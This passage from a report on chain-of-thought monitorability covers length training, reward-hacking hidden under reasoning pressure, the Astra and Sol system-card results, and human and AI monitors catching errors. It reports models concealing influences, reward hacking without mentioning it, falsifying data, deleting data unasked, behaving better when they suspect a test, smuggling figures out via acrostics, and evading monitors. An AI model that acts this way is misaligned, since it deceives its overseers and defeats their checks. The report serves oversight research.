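Developers also have a strong reason to shorten a model's reasoning, because long reasoning is slow and expensive. Some train their models to reach correct answers in fewer words. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* tested the effects of this training on three small open models, two from the Qwen3 family and one called Olmo3. The researchers trained them on competition maths using three methods of controlling response length. The first cuts off any response at a fixed length, the second penalises the model for missing a target length, and the third rewards a correct response for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem. The researchers then tested whether a monitor that saw only the chain of thought could detect two kinds of influence on the answers.

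The first was the user's own views. For example, a model might be asked whether clean-energy tax credits are sound policy after seeing messages that reveal the user's politics. Some chains of thought were up to 70 per cent shorter, but g-mean² fell only slightly, by no more than 0.08 for any model. Even very short reasoning tended to start by describing the user and what the user would probably think.

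The second was a misleading sentence added to medical exam questions. It named a wrong answer as the one colleagues believed or doctors most often chose. Most of the trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but when the target was only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2. The smaller Qwen3 model's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. If the monitor's two rates were equal, each would have fallen from about 93 to 79 per cent, and the monitor would have missed three times as many influenced answers.

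The shortened reasoning hid the influence in two ways. Some models stopped mentioning the suggestion. When the larger Qwen3 model gave the suggested wrong answer, the monitor judged that it had ignored the suggestion in 40 per cent of cases, up from 6 per cent before the training. The smaller Qwen3 model sometimes mentioned the colleagues' opinion but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion reached on clinical grounds. It did this in 37 per cent of cases, up from 11 per cent. A doctor might well find these answers more convincing than the originals, which openly attributed the choice to the colleagues' opinion.

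Length alone is a poor guide to which models have this problem. Olmo3 with the 512-token target wrote more than the larger Qwen3 model did after training with a fixed cut-off, yet Olmo3 scored 0.49 and Qwen3 scored 0.83. The loss depended mainly on how much training had shortened a model's reasoning. A deployer usually can't see this and would have to ask the developer.

Length pressure did more harm to faithfulness, which is how much the reasoning helps to predict answers to similar questions. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the models had become less consistent. In a test on diabetes records, the original Olmo3 answered yes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and no for 99 per cent of the others. After training with a medium length target, it answered yes in 91 per cent of runs for the diabetic group, about half for the prediabetic group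 and a quarter for patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented glucose as the main risk factor, so a hospital that read only the reasoning would think the model was still following the same sensible rule.

These losses are not inevitable. Rewarding the larger Qwen3 model for reasoning more briefly than in its other attempts cut the length of its reasoning by 65 per cent and slightly improved its faithfulness. An earlier study by MacDermott and colleagues found that a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability, though some models learned to get around the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. All of these results come from small models on short tasks, so they are weak evidence about the largest models or long tasks with many steps.

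### The cost of leaving the reasoning alone

If a model's reasoning shows it planning to cheat, a developer might penalise such reasoning in training. The model may then keep cheating but stop writing about it.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. The developers studied a small training run, separate from any released model, in which the training process had access to the reasoning and could reward it. They looked for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is marked. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words about hacking in the reasoning became 61 per cent less common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning,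 mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

A developer that wants to keep reasoning monitorable therefore has to give up a convenient way of improving it. Guan and colleagues say that OpenAI tries to avoid putting strong pressure on the chain of thought for this reason. Even a careful developer can apply some pressure by accident. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways this can happen, including reasoning that leaks into what the grader sees, and adds badly specified rewards as another. Rewarding only the final answer may still put pressure on the reasoning, because the same network writes the answer and the reasoning, and habits it learns for one can spread to the other.

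### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

The clearest recent example of the trade is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The important safety facts it lists include that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the evidence for both. To compare the models' behavior, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work and had each model continue them in a simulation. A monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, ran a simulated research task in which a model could falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol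 in 36 of 100.

Astra may have behaved better partly because it suspected a test. In the coding simulation, its reasoning showed such suspicion in 9.6 per cent of tasks, against 2.8 per cent for Sol. Leaving out those tasks did not shrink the gap in behaviour, but a model can suspect a test without writing that it does, which is why Apollo considers its own low rates weak evidence. The coding result is also partly circular, because OpenAI's monitor normally reads the reasoning along with the actions. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, the monitor may have missed some of its bad behaviour. That probably does not explain the whole difference, since deleting someone's data is visible from the actions alone.

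OpenAI then ran its monitorability tests on both models, with Sol as the monitor:

| What the monitor saw | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is longer |
| Actions only | Higher |
| Both | Lower at most lengths, including the very longest |

Most of the loss in the first row comes from Astra writing shorter chains of thought. More of them are empty or nearly so, and they often omit information the monitor needs. The gap is especially large at the medium setting for reasoning effort, where Astra writes much less than Sol. A deployer can recover much of the lost monitorability by choosing a higher setting, but this again takes more computation.

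Two of the tests use health questions, and their results differed. In Health Queries: Missing Evidence, Astra scored lower overall, but the gap largely closed when the researchers compared longer chains of thought of similar length. Even among short chains, Astra did no worse once the researchers excluded empty ones. A hospital could probably fix this kind of problem by making the model reason for longer.

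In Health Queries: Patient Opinion, Astra stayed harder to monitor even when it wrote at length. The patient's opinion shifted its answers, but its chain of thought contained reasons that looked independent of that opinion. The shortened Qwen3 models similarly presented a colleague's opinion as mere confirmation. Unlike with Qwen3, though, more reasoning did not help. The Astra result is more worrying for a hospital, because patients often arrive with a theory about what is wrong with them.

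Astra's final answers on the same test were more open than its reasoning. They cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's answers did, so a monitor that saw only the answers did better with Astra. OpenAI counts this as a real improvement, along with a similar result on a set of encoded science questions. Other parts of Astra's higher action-only score are less reassuring. In one test, Astra scored as more monitorable because it was worse at hiding what it had done. Both models followed instructions to smuggle confidential figures out in a document, but Astra hid them in conspicuous blocks of code, while Sol used subtler methods, such as the first letters of successive lines.

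These results all come from models that OpenAI had not asked to hide anything. When OpenAI did ask, Astra evaded monitors better than Sol did, mostly on tasks it could do without written reasoning.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that good behaviour matters more than being able to detect bad behaviour. It says it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond a limit it has not specified, unless it finds new ways to show that a model is aligned.

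### Newer models are harder to monitor

Korbak and colleagues warned in July 2025 that monitorability might be fragile. For a while the evidence was reassuring. In March 2026, six months before Astra came out, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor".

OpenAI uses two indirect signs to track the problem. The first is how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, because a monitor can only read reasoning that is written. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that Astra may be able to complete tasks this way that are about ten times as long as those earlier models could manage. The second is controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. A model that can do this while still solving the problem has some ability to control how its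 reasoning looks. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. In one case, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning, as instructed, and then answered a trivia question correctly.

High controllability does not show that a model disguises its reasoning without being asked. But OpenAI is probably not the only developer with this problem. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not exist yet.

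Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) looked for the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*. Models can do more without written reasoning if their initial training makes them better at predicting text, or if they have certain designs. Later training by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, can increase controllability, as can training on text written by other models. The researchers call both signs imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

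This makes it harder to keep reasoning readable without giving up capability, because predicting text better is much of what makes a model more capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and argues that all the leading developers should publish their figures, as OpenAI has. draganover also mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers several times. That would weaken the argument that hard problems force a model to write its reasoning down, since the argument relies on each pass being short. OpenAI is "quite confident" that design changes did not cause Astra's higher controllability.

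The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has reached a similar view from its own tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected when it set out the risks in May. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), monitors typically review a model's actions as well as its reasoning. A model with unreadable reasoning could therefore still be monitorable if its actions revealed enough, as Astra's sometimes do.

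A deployer can't rely on a monitorability score after the model changes. A bank that tested its monitor on Sol would have to test it again before switching to Astra, even if Astra did better on every measure of accuracy.

### Training that restores monitorability

Developers may be able to recover some of what they have lost. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a stage at the end of training that rewards a model for writing reasoning that is informative about its own answer. They measure this by mutual information, which for a chain of thought C and an answer Y is

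I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is a reader's uncertainty about the answer before seeing the reasoning, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If a model approves half of all loans and its reasoning always makes the decision obvious, the mutual information is one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no decision. If the reasoning gives no clue to the decision, the mutual information is zero.

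The method needs no monitor, so it avoids training the model to fool one. It improved monitorability in all three tested models that had become harder to monitor, one through compressed reasoning, one through training against a monitor, and one through training on specially written documents. In models whose monitorability had not been degraded, it made unsafe answers easier to predict from the reasoning.

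The reward doesn't rule out reasoning that predicts an answer perfectly but hides what caused it, and this matters in medicine. When Astra gives clinical reasons for an answer that really came from the patient's opinion, those reasons still predict that answer, so mutual information could be high. The results on the three degraded models suggest that the method often helps anyway, but a hospital would want to see it pass something like the Patient Opinion test and to know whether the extra training reduces accuracy.

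### Who can read the reasoning

Most of these measurements depend on the monitor being able to read the original chain of thought. Many deployers can't, because providers of leading closed models generally show customers only a summary. Even professional testers sometimes lack access. Apollo could not read Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra with GPT-5.5 instead when measuring how often the models showed awareness of being tested.

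Providers have a commercial reason to withhold the full text of a model's reasoning, since competitors could use it to train their own models. The safety argument for withholding it is that if customers read every word, the provider would have a strong incentive to train the reasoning to look presentable. The Gemini figures suggest how such training could affect the reasoning.

A summary of a model's reasoning is usually written by another model and can omit a sentence that a monitor needed, so the published scores for chain-of-thought monitoring do not apply to it. For a hospital that sees only final answers, the relevant score is the action-only one, by which Astra is easier to check than Sol. If the hospital could read everything, Sol would be easier to check. Deployers with different access could therefore sensibly choose different models.

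A provider can run the monitor itself, as OpenAI does for Astra whenever a customer's task involves tools. OpenAI's monitor reads the full chain of thought, but it checks for misaligned behaviour, such as getting around security controls. It may miss cases where the model gave too much weight to a patient's opinion or marked down a loan applicant because of where they live. A deployer concerned about such cases could ask the provider to check for them.

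A deployer could also run an open model on its own computers and see the whole chain of thought. The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, so this choice may mean lower accuracy as well as more computation. Access to the reasoning is not enough either, since in the length study the smaller open models' reasoning was available to the monitor and still misled it.

If none of this is possible, a deployer can run its own hint tests on whatever text it receives. A hospital could take 100 past cases, add a patient's mistaken opinion to each, and run every case 30 times with the opinion and 30 times without. Those 6,000 runs would show how often the opinion changes the model's answer, and whether a monitor reading the summary can tell. Even if the monitor can't, a hospital that knows patients' opinions sway the model can remove them from what it sends.

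*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish the information that deployers would otherwise have to work out for themselves. It breaks monitoring down into a chain of five conditions that must all hold, with an indicator for each. If several indicators look bad at once, the earliest one in the chain shows where monitoring first failed. Developers can choose how they measure each condition, which lets the methods improve but could make two developers' figures hard to compare. None of the indicators measures whether a hospital's own monitor follows the arguments it reads.

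## Whether people and AI monitors catch errors by reading the reasoning

Giving up accuracy for readable reasoning is worthwhile only if someone uses the reasoning to correct mistakes. In most experiments, people who see a model's reasoning are no better at spotting its errors, and they often follow its advice more, whether it is right or wrong. AI monitors do better, but much of their success comes from checking the answer rather than the reasoning. The case is stronger for reading a model's rules in an audit, before anyone relies on the model.

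### Apartment prices and beer reviews

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four online experiments with 3,800 people in total. They estimated apartment prices with help from a simple model. Some saw its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from seeing the formula.

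One of the last apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. Anyone who had read the formula could have worked out why. But in the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the formula gave estimates closer to the model's bad prediction than those who didn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, had the same result. A short formula helped people guess what the model would predict, but it didn't help them recognize when the model would be wrong.

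The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the unusual layout. In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula no longer did worse than those who didn't. In the fourth, with 800 people, a warning about the layout improved the estimates and largely removed the difference between the groups. Even then, seeing the formula gave people no advantage in correcting the model.

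These participants were members of the public who received a flat fee, so they had little reason to try hard. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues paid bonuses for accuracy. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI advising them was about as accurate as they were. Earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but usually with an AI that was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51 per cent alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87 per cent. With a gap that large, an explanation can raise accuracy just by persuading people to agree with the AI.

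On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI was right 84 per cent of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for those who also saw an explanation. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Better explanations might not have fixed this, since a human expert wrote the ones for the logic questions, including arguments supporting wrong answers.

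Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people did about 5 per cent better with an explanation than with the confidence score alone. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes and learned to distrust it.

### Clinicians and biased models

Doctors know far more about their patients than the public knows about apartment prices, so they might make better use of an explanation. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician saw three predictions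 from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The models changed this as follows:

| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

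The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss from the biased model (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may help a little, but even a recovery of 7.2 points would be well short of the full loss.

Experts can look at plain evidence of a fault and not act on it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. A heat map is an explanation added to an opaque model, so this result does not directly apply to a scoring table.

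Heat maps also add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw an AI's prediction, and to 88.5 per cent when they also saw a heat map. The second increase was not statistically significant.

### Doctors reading a language model's reasoning

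The most encouraging trial comes from radiology. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 US radiologists on 20 cases each, with a short history and one or two scans per case. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to a diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

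Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors, but their other results give little support for this. GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80 per cent against 75), so some of the gain came from better advice. The step-by-step format still did better in an analysis that adjusted for this. But on the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference.

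How often the radiologists followed GPT-4's advice is more revealing:

| GPT-4's advice | Step-by-step reasoning | Diagnosis only |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, sound explanation | 91% | 90% |
| Right diagnosis, faulty explanation | 94% | 81% |
| Wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation | 30% | 31% |

Radiologists who read the full reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost none. They also accepted right diagnoses just as readily when the reasoning was faulty. They seem to have judged the diagnosis on their own knowledge and paid little attention to whether the argument was sound. The trial included only four wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning, so these comparisons are rough. Radiologists who saw the ranked list did clearly worse, following a wrong first choice at least 63 per cent of the time.

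A study of rare blood diseases is consistent with this interpretation. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. The benefit was much smaller when the lists were biased, and adding the model's chain of thought did not restore it.

Citations can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and with a language model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Physicians who were wrong switched to the model's correct answer 34 per cent of the time without a citation and 77 per cent with one. Physicians who were right resisted the model's wrong answer 92 per cent of the time without a citation but only 35 per cent with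 one.

If the citations caused these differences, they raised accuracy by 43 points in cases where the model was right and lowered it by 57 points where it was wrong. They would therefore improve accuracy overall only if cases where the model could correct the doctor were at least 1.3 times as common as cases where it could mislead the doctor. That may well be true of a strong model, but a hospital would then be relying on the model's accuracy rather than on its doctors' checks.

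### Why readers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, but they were still wrong more often than right.

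Language models make this worse by producing convincing arguments for wrong answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested people who could not check a model's answers. Reasoning traces and explanations written after the answer both made people more likely to accept it, whether or not it was correct. Patients and other lay readers may be especially poor judges of medical explanations. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), lay readers rated every model's explanations about equally good, while physicians saw more differences between them.

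A model can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) gives the example of a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student may do well in exams, but will fail when the diagnosis depends on a subtle sign in a heart tracing. The paper also finds that consistent answers, and agreement on an answer, can conceal reasoning that differs or that the model made up afterwards. So a doctor who asks a model the same question three times and gets the same answer has learned little about its reasoning.

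Checking an argument also takes time that a busy doctor or loan officer may not have. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people did three tasks with a chatbot whose answers contained planted misinformation. The people who were misled most tended to skim the answers and copy them whole, while more careful users read them through and took only the relevant parts. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, notes that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Longer reasoning, which usually helps AI monitors catch errors, could therefore make people more likely to miss them.

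### AI monitors and known answers

An AI monitor can read every word of an argument and still judge it by its conclusion. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models as monitors in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from three leading models, and combined the judgements of human experts and other AI models to find the first false step in each. The monitors had to say whether a solution contained an error and, if so, where the first one was.

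The main score was balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, so guessing scores 0.5. G-mean² multiplies the two rates instead.

| What the monitor saw | Balanced accuracy | First error located exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Whole solution and the correct answer | 0.796 | 38% |
| Whole solution, no correct answer | 0.637 | 26% |
| One step at a time, no correct answer | 0.614 | 20% |

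A monitor judging each step as it appears, without a known answer, scores 0.18 lower than one that has the finished solution and the answer key. Most of the drop comes from losing the answer key. Hiding the later steps lowers the score by only another 0.02 on average, which may partly reflect how the test counted errors. The test treated a whole solution as flagged if the monitor flagged any step, so false alarms built up. If a monitor wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 46 per cent of sound 12-step solutions.

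The answer key mostly helped monitors notice wrong answers. When the final answer was wrong, the key raised the share of faulty solutions they caught by 30 percentage points. When the final answer was right but the reasoning contained an error, the share fell by 8 points, though the interval runs from a 20-point fall to a 3-point rise. A program that only compared the final answer with the key would have scored 0.888, better than the average monitor.

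Yeadon and colleagues then gave monitors false answer keys. When the key matched a solution's wrong answer, the share of faulty solutions that monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key. In 98 of the 177 cases where a monitor had found the exact first error without a key, it judged the solution sound when given the false key. Monitors flagged correct solutions more often when a false key contradicted them, usually identifying a sound step in the middle as the error.

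Deployers could easily make this mistake by accident. A bank that tests a monitor on past loan decisions, and tells it which decisions were "correct", might give a high score to a monitor that can't follow the reasoning. Of the 99 questions that the researchers examined closely, 16 had a wrong or defective reference answer. If the bank's labels have similar errors, it might also come to trust a monitor that repeats the bank's old mistakes. In real use, nobody knows yet whether the borrower will repay, so the bank should test the monitor without telling it the outcome.

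Individual monitors' scores varied widely around the average. Without the answer key, the best monitor, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 0.844 and the worst scored 0.525. Strong monitors can evidently check much of the reasoning themselves, although Fable 5 was also among those most affected by a matching false key. The results for right answers with faulty reasoning are less certain because there were only 24 such solutions, and the error undermined the main argument in only two of them.

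Monitors can also read a model's honest admission and see nothing wrong with it. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, planted misleading cues in questions for six open models. In one example, a model openly said it was relying on a planted cue, and the monitor called this a reasonable use of the information. False alarms were more common than misses. For Qwen3-14B, the researchers estimate that in 54.7 per cent of cases the monitor flagged a response even though the model had kept its original answer. A hospital using such a monitor would need many staff to review the flags.

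### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Even a perfect reader cannot find an influence that never appears in the text. Korbak and colleagues argued that a model has to write down some of its reasoning on hard problems. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues found that this written reasoning can still leave out important influences (*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, 2026).

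In their main medical test, they had small open models choose between ten thyroid conditions, using a patient's details and laboratory results. They removed one detail at a time, such as the patient's sex, and generated at least 1,000 new chains of thought to see how often the diagnosis changed. To ensure that the model needed its reasoning, they separately examined cases where it had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the right diagnosis without reasoning.

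The patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of Qwen3-8B's correct diagnoses in these cases, and an entry about the drug thyroxine influenced at least 24 per cent. These figures cover only cases where removing the detail lowered the model's accuracy by more than 8 percentage points. The chains of thought almost never presented either detail as a reason. Many repeated the patient's details at the start, but the researchers did not count this as disclosing an influence.

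A further test suggests that the patient's sex affected the model's reasoning. When the researchers added the patient's sex only after the model had settled on an answer, it had about 7 per cent of its usual effect. Most of the effect must therefore have come earlier, perhaps through slight changes in how the model weighed each laboratory result. A monitor could follow every step of such reasoning without seeing that the model would have made a different diagnosis from the same results if the patient had been of the other sex.

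Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work better when an influence requires many consecutive steps of its own. If so, a monitor may be better at catching a model that has to plan a fraud than one that slightly favours a group of patients or borrowers. The models they tested had 31 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may behave differently.

### What improves detection

The best-supported way to help people catch errors is to have them examine the case carefully before the model influences them. In the apartment experiments, asking participants for an estimate first and warning them about unusual cases both removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula. A hospital could ask doctors to record a provisional diagnosis before they see the model's, or flag patients who differ from those in the model's training data.

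Judging first may also make a model's suggestions less useful to doctors. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors much more before they had formed a view than afterwards. In a hospital with a very accurate model, judging first might therefore prevent more good corrections than errors. Asking doctors to judge first makes most sense when their own judgement is good and a wrong answer from the model would do serious harm.

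General training in AI is not enough alone to make people catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 14 percentage points lower after adjustment, and the loss was probably larger on the three cases with planted errors, since the score covers all six. About 70 per cent of each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

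Showing people how sure the model is may help them more than showing its reasons. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, participants who saw only the AI's answer and a confidence score did better than both the AI and unaided people. The researchers also tried explaining the second most likely answer when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with uncertain advice less often, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. This approach requires well-calibrated confidence scores, and the researchers had to correct the AI's scores in the review tasks.

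AI monitors benefit from several changes. OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions gives a monitor more information. The trials with doctors mostly used fixed advice, so they don't show whether questioning the model helps people too. Yang and colleagues trained a monitor to give a structured judgement and point to the evidence for it. On six of the eight types of planted cue, it had the best balance between missed influences and false alarms. Monitors, too, may do better when they judge a solution before seeing the correct answer. Those that did so went on to pinpoint 42 per cent of first errors, against 38 per cent for those that had the answer from the start.

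Evidence is most useful for catching errors if it is reliable and does not come from the model. A new blood test can contradict a diagnosis, and a payslip can contradict a stated income. A citation helps only if someone opens the source and checks whether it supports the advice.

### Reviewing cases and auditing models

Nearly all of the human experiments tested whether people can catch errors in individual cases, as a doctor does when reviewing one patient's diagnosis. Their poor results do not show that transparency is useless to an auditor checking whether a model makes a certain kind of mistake across many patients.

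For the apartment study, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues needed apartments that the model would price badly. They found them by reading the model's formula, which put a very high value on extra bathrooms without considering the number of bedrooms. They note that an opaque model would have taken much more work to analyse. The participants had the same formula, but they also had to price an apartment and were not told to look for faults.

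The pneumonia team's discovery about asthma also came from reading rules. People reviewing individual cases might well have missed it, because a low risk score for one asthmatic patient might look reasonable, particularly if the patient's other results were good. An auditor can also spend a week on a model that a doctor has two minutes to check. But the case for audits rests on examples like these, and the pneumonia team missed other faults of the same kind when it read the rules.

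A language model has no short rule that an auditor can read, so the auditor has to run tests. Bürger and colleagues found the effect of a patient's sex by comparing thousands of answers, and they stress that this method cannot show which individual answers sex changed. Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis 50 per cent of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40 per cent when it doesn't. An auditor would need roughly 390 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A reviewer who saw only one run could not tell whether sex had mattered.

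These tests also work on opaque models, so a hospital can use them without giving up accuracy. But an auditor can test only the details they think of, whereas a scoring table lets anyone see every detail that counts and how many points it adds.

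## Calculating the accuracy loss worth accepting

A model that makes more errors can still do less harm if people or monitors catch enough of them. The largest accuracy loss worth accepting therefore depends on each model's catch rate, the share of its errors that oversight detects and corrects before they do harm. The numbers in this example are illustrative, so a hospital or bank would need to use its own.

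### The cost of a case

Suppose a deployer is choosing between an opaque model, A, and a monitorable model, B. The average cost per case of using either one is

e(1 − d)C + [ed + (1 − e)f]R + m

where

- e is the model's error rate
- d is the catch rate
- f is the false alarm rate, the share of correct answers that the monitor flags
- C is the harm done by an uncaught error
- R is the cost of reviewing a flagged case
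- m is the cost of running the model and its monitor on one case.

The first term is the harm from uncaught errors. The square brackets contain the share of cases that someone has to review, which consists of caught errors and false alarms.

When an uncaught error costs far more than a review, the first term makes up nearly all of the total. B then does less harm than A if

e_B / e_A < (1 − d_A) / (1 − d_B)

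The right-hand side is the break-even error ratio, which is how many times A's error rate B's can be before B becomes the worse choice. C cancels out, so the deployer doesn't need to estimate how much harm an uncaught error does, as long as the harm is the same for both models.

Suppose A is wrong in 4 per cent of cases, and oversight catches 30 per cent of its errors and 60 per cent of B's. The ratio of the shares missed is 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, so B may be wrong in up to 7 per cent of cases. In 10,000 cases, A would then make 400 errors and B 700, but 280 would go uncaught with either model. If oversight catches only 35 per cent of B's errors, the ratio drops to 1.08 and the limit to about 4.3 per cent, so the accuracy loss worth accepting shrinks from 3 percentage points to about 0.3. Since most experiments found that people catch few or no extra errors by reading a model's reasoning, a deployer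 relying on human readers should start from something like the lower figure.

Suppose B is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, an uncaught error costs $10,000, a review costs $50, and both models have a false alarm rate of 5 per cent.

| Cost per case | A (d = 0.3) | B (d = 0.6) | B (d = 0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncaught errors | $280.00 | $200.00 | $325.00 |
| Reviews | $3.00 | $3.88 | $3.25 |
| Total before running costs | $283.00 | $203.88 | $328.25 |

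B saves $79 per case with the higher catch rate and loses $45 with the lower one. Running costs would hardly change these figures. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, cite cases where monitoring adds 20 per cent to the cost of running a model. If the model costs 2 cents per case, monitoring would add 0.4 cents.

To include every cost in the limit on B's error rate, the deployer can set the two totals equal and solve for e_B:

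limit = (K_A − f_B R − m_B) / [(1 − d_B)C + (d_B − f_B)R]

Here K_A is A's total cost per case. If d_B is 0.6 and there are no running costs, the limit is 6.96 per cent, compared with 7 per cent from the simple ratio.

### False alarms that spoil correct answers

The formula assumes that a review leaves a correct answer unchanged, but it might not. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested models by inserting a tag signalling low confidence into sound but unfinished derivations, as a mistaken monitor might. When the prompt also asked the models to rethink, they kept the right answer between 53 and 84 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

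The paper works out how often a monitor's flags must be right for it to raise accuracy overall:

break-even precision = Δ_clean / (Δ_err + Δ_clean)

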